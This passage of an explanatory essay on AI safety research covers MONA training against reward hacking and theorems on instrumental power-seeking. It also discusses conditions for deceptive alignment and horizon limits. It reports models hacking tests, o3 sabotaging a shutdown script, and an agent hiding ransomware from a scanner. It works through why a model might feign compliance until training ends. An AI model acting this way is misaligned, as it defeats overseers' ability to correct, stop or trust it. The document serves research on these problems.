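where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the future. The overseer can be a person, a team or another model, but has to make the estimate without seeing what the action eventually leads to.

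TD-MPC2 also gets most of its foresight from an evaluator, but that evaluator learns from the rewards that followed earlier actions. It can give a high value to a strategy that no person understands if the strategy led to high rewards. MONA's evaluator includes only the consequences the overseer foresaw. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the first source "foresight-via-optimization" and the second "foresight-via-reward".

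If the approval equals the discounted value $v_*$ of the next situation, MONA's objective is the right-hand side of the Bellman relation, and the trained agent acts optimally. The approval can also come from an imperfect expert. Suppose an expert on the earlier small map always goes left at the start out of habit, but knows that the first corridor cell is worth 8.1. The approval for going right is then $0.9 \times 8.1 = 7.29$, so the agent learns to go right and does better than the expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the value of continuing with the expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert from every situation.

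The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after long thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves the person considers good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano expected mistakes in this design to be fairly harmless. A careless overseer would produce a careless agent, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal might work against its users.

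MONA is a way to train an agent, whereas Christiano's proposal describes how an agent chooses. MONA's one-step horizon therefore determines only which rewards training counts when it makes an action more or less likely. It doesn't limit lookahead depth, so a language model trained this way could still write out a twenty-step plan before each action. In the reverse case, TD-MPC2 searches only a short way ahead, but its training counts distant rewards. Limiting how far a planner looks ahead when it acts is a separate safety proposal.

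### The incentive theorem

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to work out which things the training objective gives an agent reason to influence. An agent has a *control incentive* on something if its action can affect that thing, which can in turn affect a reward that counts towards the objective for that action.

In ordinary training, an action changes the situation, which changes the next, and so on, and each situation affects a reward that the agent is trained to maximize. The agent therefore has a control incentive on every later situation and reward. In MONA, the agent is trained to maximize only the immediate reward and the approval, so it has a control incentive on these two and on the situation that directly affects them, but not on anything later.

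The theorem doesn't make the approval itself safe. The agent still has a reason to make an action look better to the overseer than it is, but it gains nothing by acting now to get a better rating several steps later.

### Blocking the camera

The clearest test is Camera Dropbox, a small grid world based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. An agent on a 4×4 grid can push two boxes into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera points along the bottom row towards the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The designers want it to push in one box, but the agent can block the camera with one box, then push both into the hole and score twice.

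Suppose the intended route takes six moves from some starting position and the hack takes sixteen. The intended route earns $1 - 0.06 = 0.94$ and the hack earns $2 - 0.16 = 1.84$, so ordinary training favours the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval as the value of a policy that does the task as intended. In this example, a first move towards the hole leaves five moves, so its approval is 0.95. A first move towards blocking the camera might leave seven, for an approval of 0.93. After subtracting the 0.01 penalty for the first move, the totals are 0.94 and 0.92, neither of which includes the point for the second box, so an agent trained with MONA heads for the hole.

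### Varying the horizon and the approval

Training can also count the rewards of the next $M$ steps. MONA is the case where $M = 1$. When $M$ covers the whole episode, each step is trained on every reward through the end of the episode, as in ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues varied $M$ and added random noise to the approval to imitate a less reliable overseer. They plotted how often the agent failed the task, did it as intended or hacked it.

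With perfect approval, the agent did the task as intended at $M = 1$, but the hack returned at longer horizons, so good approval alone did not prevent hacking. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. Even when the noise was large, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

The example suggests why. The two first moves differ by only 0.02 in approval, so if each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent picks the wrong move 44% of the time. A six-step horizon includes the full point for the first box, which gives the agent a more reliable signal. The horizon must be about sixteen steps long to include the second point, so at lengths in between, the agent can learn the task but not the hack.

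Results from a variant of the grid fit this explanation. It had four partly transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. When the hack required more boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. However, designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they couldn't use such results to choose a safe horizon.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA worked only because its agents never came across the hack during training. They took a neural network that always hacked and trained it further with MONA. The network stopped hacking and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a network starting from scratch, so MONA can remove a hack that the agent already knows.

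### Writing tests and then passing them

A second experiment used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first step, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and another copy of Gemini rated whether each test was valid and correct. Nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. In the second step, the model wrote code and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed.

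With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Both methods used the same ratings and rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also gave the first step, writing tests, credit for the reward from the second, writing code, so the model was rewarded for writing easy tests.

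The researchers told the model in training to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which made it weaker in one way than the model that rated the tests. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well MONA works when an agent is more capable than its overseer.

### Why approval must not depend on results

An overseer might try to improve its approval by waiting to see how each action turns out, but this can lead MONA to reinforce a hack. Suppose the overseer in Camera Dropbox rates each move by letting an older, fixed copy of the agent finish the episode and counting the points. If that copy tends to push any box it finds into the hole, blocking the camera first leads to two points instead of one. The blocking move then gets a high rating, and MONA reinforces it. The agent is still trained to maximize only the immediate rating, but that rating now includes the extra point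 from the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues saw this in a separate experiment with language models, where an agent learned to steer a fixed copy into completing the hack. At the extreme, an overseer could play out every episode in the real environment and use the final reward as the approval, which would be ordinary training again.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of safer options. The most cautious overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, since people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't carry out. The researchers therefore expect that overseers will often do better to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task. An overseer could also ask a prediction market, but traders might foresee that a hack will score well and bid up its rating without mentioning that it is a hack.

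It may be safe to let the overseer see a little of what happens next. In the discussion under the blog post, Rohin Shah recommends showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the screen that appears right after each action. This would help the overseer avoid simple mistakes, such as approving a click on the wrong link.

### Approval from a learned evaluator

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from an exact calculation, which no real overseer could match. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this calculation with two small learned classifiers. One predicted the probability that a move was part of the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it was part of the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

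| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from result files that DeepMind published, so they are not an independent replication. The third row comes from a short pilot run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An episode can last 50 steps, so the agent may have completed only about 30 episodes. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack. Most settings were also run only once. With longer training, the agent might learn the task, or learn to exploit errors in the classifiers, as happens when language models over-optimize a learned reward model.

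Heath's classifiers also needed examples labelled as hacking. An overseer who can supply these already knows what the hack looks like, but MONA's main attraction is that it should work when the overseer doesn't know what to look for.

### Lost performance and single-step hacks

MONA gives up strategies that the overseer can't understand, including good ones. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players at first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would probably have rated it poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

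Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. A baffling move that wins at Go is a good move because the reward is exactly right, but when the reward might be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or a hack. They propose MONA for much more capable systems, and for special cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable. They don't otherwise recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still detect and fix.

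One example in the MONA paper is an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware. A scanner might catch the malicious code at first. If developers then use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the agent is still rewarded for the money it makes later. With MONA, compressing the code brings no extra reward unless the overseer thinks compression is useful.

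MONA does nothing to prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that just listed the expected answer to each test. A penalty of 0.002 points per character removed the incentive to do this, since ten branches of 60 characters each would lose 1.2 points, more than the 1 point available for passing every test. But this fix depended on the designers knowing about the problem.

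Farquhar and colleagues reply that single steps are easier to judge and usually do less harm, and that designers can make the steps smaller. A step has to be small enough that the agent can't do anything unacceptable within it, which could severely restrict a very capable agent.

One reader of the blog post asked whether training would just produce actions that impress the overseer but achieve nothing. Shah thinks this is unlikely for agents of modest ability. If an agent is booking a restaurant table and the overseer wrongly approves a click on the menu, the overseer can see at the next step that the agent is on the wrong page and approve going back. The agent would be inefficient but not useless.

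### Planning inside a myopically trained model

Richard Ngo raised a more basic objection, which Farquhar and colleagues discuss as a limitation of their method. Training for the next step doesn't necessarily produce a model that looks only one step ahead. If the overseer rewards actions for their long-term usefulness, a model can get more approval by working out long-term consequences itself.

In principle, the two kinds of training can even favour identical behaviour. For any approval function $M(s,a)$, define a reward

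$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Under this reward, $M$ satisfies the Bellman relation, so the action with the highest approval is also the best action for an agent that maximises all its future rewards. Myopic training therefore doesn't rule out any particular policy, and its safety depends on what the overseer approves of.

In ordinary training, a situation with a mistakenly high reward can attract the agent from many steps away. With MONA, it attracts the agent only from one step away, unless the overseer also overrates the steps that lead there. The overrated side passage on the small map was a similar case. But an overseer who can predict distant results well enough to train a capable agent might also be misled by the results they predict, and would then approve the earlier steps too.

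The model may also have goals of its own, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran to the wall. It could reason that an action now would commit its future steps to those goals, and take that action if it also looked good to the overseer. MONA's training doesn't reward this reasoning, but it can't penalise it when the action gets full approval. Farquhar and colleagues call this a reasonable concern and say the method offers no guarantees.

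The MONA experiments left little room for such planning. The Camera Dropbox agents were tables of values or small networks, and the language model in the programming task had only two steps and was told not to write out any reasoning.

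## Power-seeking and deception arguments without the assumption of full search

An agent with a goal of its own may have a reason to stop people from switching it off, almost whatever the goal is. Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) calls this kind of pattern *instrumental convergence*. Some intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, would improve the chances of achieving many different final goals, so Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. The argument needs much less search than people often assume when they picture an agent going through long plans and noticing that every one fails if it is switched off.

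### A choice about switching off

Suppose an agent can switch off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on, which lets it pick one of three others. Nobody knows which goal the agent will have, so let the four rewards be independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Four agents score the option of staying on in different ways:

| How the agent scores staying on | Average score | Chance of staying on |
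|---|---|---|
| Full search for the best of the three outcomes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| One step, with optimal stored values | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| One step, with values averaged over random continuations | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One step, counting everything later as zero | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns match because the reward for switching off has probability $x$ of being below any given $x$ between 0 and 1. The best of three such rewards averages 3/4, while their mean averages 1/2.

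The agent with optimal stored values is as biased towards staying on as the one that searches, because its training has already picked out the best continuation. The agent with averaged values considers the same later outcomes but has no bias. The bias therefore comes from maximization, which can happen during training or when the agent chooses. With 99 outcomes available after staying on, the two maximizing agents would stay on 99% of the time, while the averaging agent would still do so 50% of the time.

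The evaluator doesn't have to be accurate, either. If it scored the four outcomes at random, regardless of the real rewards, an agent that maximized those scores would still stay on three times in four. Foresight does matter, because the agent is less likely to stay on if it discounts later outcomes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the chance falls to 49% if the three outcomes reached by staying on come four steps later than the outcome of switching off.

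The power-seeking argument has four premises, which make different demands on the agent:

| Premise | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| More of its possible goals favour staying on | Nothing, since this depends on the environment and the range of goals |
| Later outcomes affect its choice | Foresight, from search or stored values |
| It favours the best outcome it could reach | Maximization, in training or at the time |
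| It can stay on when people try to stop it | An evaluator general enough for that situation, or a deep search with an accurate world model |

### The theorem on optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a more general result. They define the power of a situation $s$ as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions $R$ it might have:

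$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the optimal value under $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each final outcome in the example lasts forever, staying on has a power of 3/4 and switching off has a power of 1/2.

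The theorem applies to any reward function, even if its rewards aren't evenly spread, and covers every way of reassigning those rewards among situations. In the example, four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. Six give the highest reward to switching off, and 18 to an outcome that requires staying on. More generally, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, under certain conditions at least as many arrangements favour the first action as the second. The result implies that agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited time tend to avoid shutdown, as long as they can't leave the shutdown state and could settle in other states instead.

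These results cover optimal agents that fully observe an environment with finitely many situations. Even for these agents, gaining power can be a waste of time. Suppose one road leads to a junction with access to three outcomes, while a shortcut leads directly to two of them. The junction gives the agent more power (3/4 compared with 2/3). But an agent that knows its goal takes the longer road only if the third outcome is the best, which happens a third of the time.

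Power also depends on what an agent knows how to do. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with five final outcomes, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average, one that can reach three outcomes gets 3/4, and one that can reach all five gets 5/6. An agent that can't reach the two hidden outcomes may do better to avoid the room that contains them, although an optimal agent would have more power there.

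### From optimal agents to trained ones

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that the agent is optimal and consider any procedure that takes a goal as input and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if swapping parts of the goal can redirect it from the first set to the second. If each goal that leads to the first set has $n$ such variants, all distinct, then at least $n$ times as many goals lead to the second set.

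In their example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and reach a cherry or an apple. If a goal gives death a value of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes Pac-Man go right. So at least twice as many goals lead to survival as to death.

A procedure that picks one of the three final outcomes at random also survives two times in three, so maximization isn't necessary. But choosing an outcome at random is different from choosing each move at random, which Turner and Tadepalli compare to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. The averaging agent in the switching-off example has no bias because it evaluates its first move as if all later moves were random.

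The goal also has to concern later outcomes. The character in the video game Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves. Suppose only one of them, climbing down a ladder, avoids death. An agent with a random goal about outcomes would usually climb down, because most outcomes require being alive. An agent with a random goal about the first move alone would climb down only one time in five, so it would usually die.

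For trained agents, retargetability is a property of the training process. The algorithm DQN never learned to leave the game's first room, so no choice of rewards for items could make it fetch an item from another room. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If an agent stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two rewards and retraining produces an agent that leaves. The trained agent doesn't need to search for the sword, because exploration during training already found the route.

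Requiring a training procedure to be retargetable is weaker than requiring that a finished agent can be given a new goal, since it allows retraining. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and so will eventually produce agents that seek power. They accept that the result isn't worrying if the agent shares human interests, and doesn't apply if the procedure can't be redirected. They also note that training on a reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will adopt that reward as its goal, as the CoinRun experiments showed.

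### How far the idea predicts behaviour

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks whether power can be shown to be useful without special assumptions about rewards or environments. The agents maximize expected utility, but their preferences over outcomes are unknown. An option gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

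If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random preferences is more likely to choose it. If the option extends the range of possible outcomes in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it and accept some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this account, because a living agent could do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death. Information also fits, because an agent can always ignore it.

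Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict which ones such agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first option, because it guarantees success and the second succeeds with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

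The argument is more predictive if an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive for almost any goal. If many powerful parties compete and seeking power is risky, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what an agent will do. Tarsney also points out that one agent can have power without reducing another's. For example, when a group of very deferential friends orders a pizza, each has complete control over the toppings.

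Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it worse off. In the switching-off example, suppose the agent must resist people to stay on and succeeds with probability $q$. If failing just means switching off as before, the agent loses nothing by trying, so it resists 75% of the time however small $q$ is. If failing earns a reward of zero, it resists with probability $3q/4$, which is only 7.5% when $q$ is 10%. Penalizing failed resistance can therefore remove most of the bias, as long as the agent's evaluator accounts for the penalty.

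### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that these results fall well short of showing a risk of catastrophe. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An argument for existential risk has to show that many AI agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

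One common argument is that people will deploy misaligned AI systems, meaning ones with undesirable goals, and that these systems will seek power over people. Thorstad replies that a system that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if the systems hardly mind disempowering humanity, or value something else enough to outweigh that. Thorstad accepts that training can produce wrong goals, but argues that the clearest examples come from very simple agents. Language models, by contrast, understand what people mean. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

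Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. The first is that the theorem mainly concerns avoiding shutdown. An agent can avoid shutdown and keep its options open in order to save whales, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent's plans would harm anyone.

Another objection is that designers could defeat the argument by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland had ten final outcomes with independent random rewards, the agent in the switching-off example would stay out of it only 3 times in 13. A sophisticated agent would presumably value all ten about equally because they are so similar. But then the number of outcomes doesn't determine what an agent will do, and the original argument also relied on counting outcomes.

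The third objection is that most rearrangements of an agent's values may never have been likely. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives the values of a possible person, but not of someone Thorstad could easily have become. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more harmful rearrangements without making any of them more likely.

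These objections seem right about what the theorems can show. Counting possible goals doesn't predict which goals an agent will have unless training selects goals in roughly the way the count assumes. But the objections don't show that training will select good goals. GPT-4o's answer is evidence that it understood the question, but understanding may not control behaviour. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, o3 knew that OpenAI's leadership disapproved of broken promises but broke one anyway. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what an agent's evaluator scores highly, and deeper search wouldn't settle it. An evaluator that correctly scored human disempowerment as terrible in every situation would keep an agent from choosing it at any search depth.

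There is some direct evidence that models trained to reason can resist shutdown. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

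This took very little lookahead, because the script was the only thing stopping the model from finishing its task. It also doesn't show that o3 valued survival, since training may have rewarded models for getting past obstacles. A test in which the shutdown comes after the last problem would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Deception without a long plan

An agent that expects people to correct or shut it down might hide its goal instead of resisting openly. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for a model to become deceptively aligned:

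| Condition | What the model needs |
|---|---|
| Its goal extends beyond the next change to its weights | Foresight |
| It knows that training is selecting it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is | Knowledge general enough to cover its own situation |
| It expects the threat of modification to end eventually | Foresight and the same general knowledge |

None of these conditions requires a deep search. Suppose a model can act on its own goal now and gain 1 by its own standards, after which training removes the goal. Alternatively, it can comply for $n$ rounds until training ends, then gain 1 in every later round. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, complying is worth $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. Deception is therefore worth more than acting now if training ends within 21 rounds when $\gamma = 0.9$ and within 458 rounds when $\gamma = 0.99$, but it never is when $\gamma = 0.5$.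 A model could find this out by searching many rounds ahead, or by storing a value for "people still trust me" and comparing it with 1, which takes one step.

It is harder to explain how a model would learn that value. A model still in training has never experienced what comes after training, so a narrow evaluator like the CoinRun critic would have nothing to learn from. A broad evaluator might generalize from other cases. A language model trained on text about employees on probation, undercover agents and politicians before elections might judge in a single sentence that it is better to keep quiet for now. Deceptive alignment therefore depends more on the evaluator's generality than on lookahead depth.

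Hubinger and colleagues state their conditions for models that search, but the same calculation would favour deception for a policy that had learned this judgement. The version of o3 that broke its promise apparently aimed for a good grade and wasn't waiting for training to end, so it wasn't deceptively aligned.

Deception also has to be consistent. If a model has a 1% chance of revealing its goal in each round, it has an 81% chance of staying undetected for 21 rounds but only a 1% chance over 458. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors vary more when the models reason for longer, which is weak evidence against deception that relies on long reasoning every time. A simple learned habit of appearing compliant might be more reliable.

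### Does strong search find every flaw?

Another argument for danger assumes that any learned evaluator overrates some plans, that a strong search will find one of them, and that the agent will then carry it out. As with best-of-n sampling, the search has to be wide enough to include such a plan, but it doesn't have to be deep.

Training, like search, can find flaws in an evaluator. Over millions of attempts, a policy may learn to exploit a flaw, even if it never compares plans once trained. The adversary that beat KataGo, for example, found its attack in training.

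Alexander Turner's essay *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) uses this problem to argue against designs in which one part of the agent proposes plans and tries to get a high score from another part that grades them. Suppose the grader is meant to estimate how many diamonds a plan would produce. A plan that exploits an error in the grader to get an enormous estimate fully achieves the proposing part's goal, even if it produces no diamonds. The better the proposing part becomes at finding plans, the closer to perfect the grader has to be.

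Turner compares two children. One cares about working hard, and the other about doing whatever their mother would judge to be hard work. The second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her. The first child may misjudge what counts as hard work, but has no reason to look for those mistakes. Turner therefore recommends trying to build agents that value diamonds and use their own judgements of plans as a tool for getting them.

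An agent that values diamonds still has to choose between plans, and the plan it rates highest is still likely to be overrated. How overrated it is depends on how the agent gets its plans. An agent that considers ten sensible plans suggested by experience will meet far fewer extreme errors than one that looks for the highest possible score, and it may also recognise that an incredibly high score is probably a mistake. But if developers train such an agent hard on a flawed reward, training may still build the flaw into its values.

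In discussions with Richard Ngo published in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that plans powerful enough to achieve very difficult things in the real world are dangerous whatever kind of system produced them. An effective plan has to deal with obstacles, including people who might interfere. On this view, it makes little difference whether the plan comes from a tree search, a single pass through a network or a person reading out a machine's suggestions.

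This version doesn't depend on lookahead depth, although whatever produces the plan needs information about the consequences of actions, as the theorem on world models suggests. The weak point is the claim that most effective plans are harmful. For example, the agents that settled the Navier–Stokes problem didn't need to control anyone. Plans to change the physical world or outcompete other people involve many more obstacles of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind, so the argument is stronger for such plans than for mathematics.

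### Limiting the horizon

If an agent's foresight makes it dangerous, designers could try to limit how far ahead it plans. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent that keeps acting indefinitely but always plans as if the world would end after $N$ steps. Holtman expects three safety benefits. The agent never develops abilities that would be useful only after $N$ steps, so people can more easily predict what it will do. Mistakes in its reward function about the distant future have no immediate effect. And in an open conflict, people can exploit its short-sightedness.

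All three benefits depend on the agent giving no value to what happens after step $N$. Adding a value function like TD-MPC2's would restore the long-term incentives without making the search deeper.

A short horizon also doesn't remove incentives for actions that benefit the agent within it. Suppose an agent makes one paperclip per step and expects someone to press its stop button after two more steps. Blocking the button takes two steps, during which it makes nothing. With a horizon of ten steps, blocking the button yields eight paperclips and allowing the shutdown yields two. With a horizon of four, both yield two, so the agent gains nothing by blocking. The safe limit on the horizon depends on how quickly the agent can block the button, and a more capable agent might do it in one step.

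Holtman proposes a separate design for stop buttons, in which the agent plans in an imagined world where the button does nothing. This removes the agent's direct reason to protect itself, but an indirect one can remain. An agent that wants paperclips might plan to threaten people into making them, and predict that the threats will work better if it first blocks access to the button. Holtman therefore adds a safeguard that stops the agent if it expects to achieve its goals too well, but accepts that no combination of such measures can eliminate the risk.

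Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) also treats short-term goals as helpful, since power often takes time to gain and use. But this help is limited because Carlsmith expects people to want AI systems that pursue long-term goals. Running a company, for example, requires investments that take years to pay off. If overseers approve each step for its long-term effects, as in MONA, they have to foresee those effects in the agent's place, and they become responsible for noticing anything harmful.

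### What keeps current risk low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. It also acknowledges that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

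In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for the evaluation group METR. Their best guess in October was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

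That reason for low risk could weaken quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, also judged that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.
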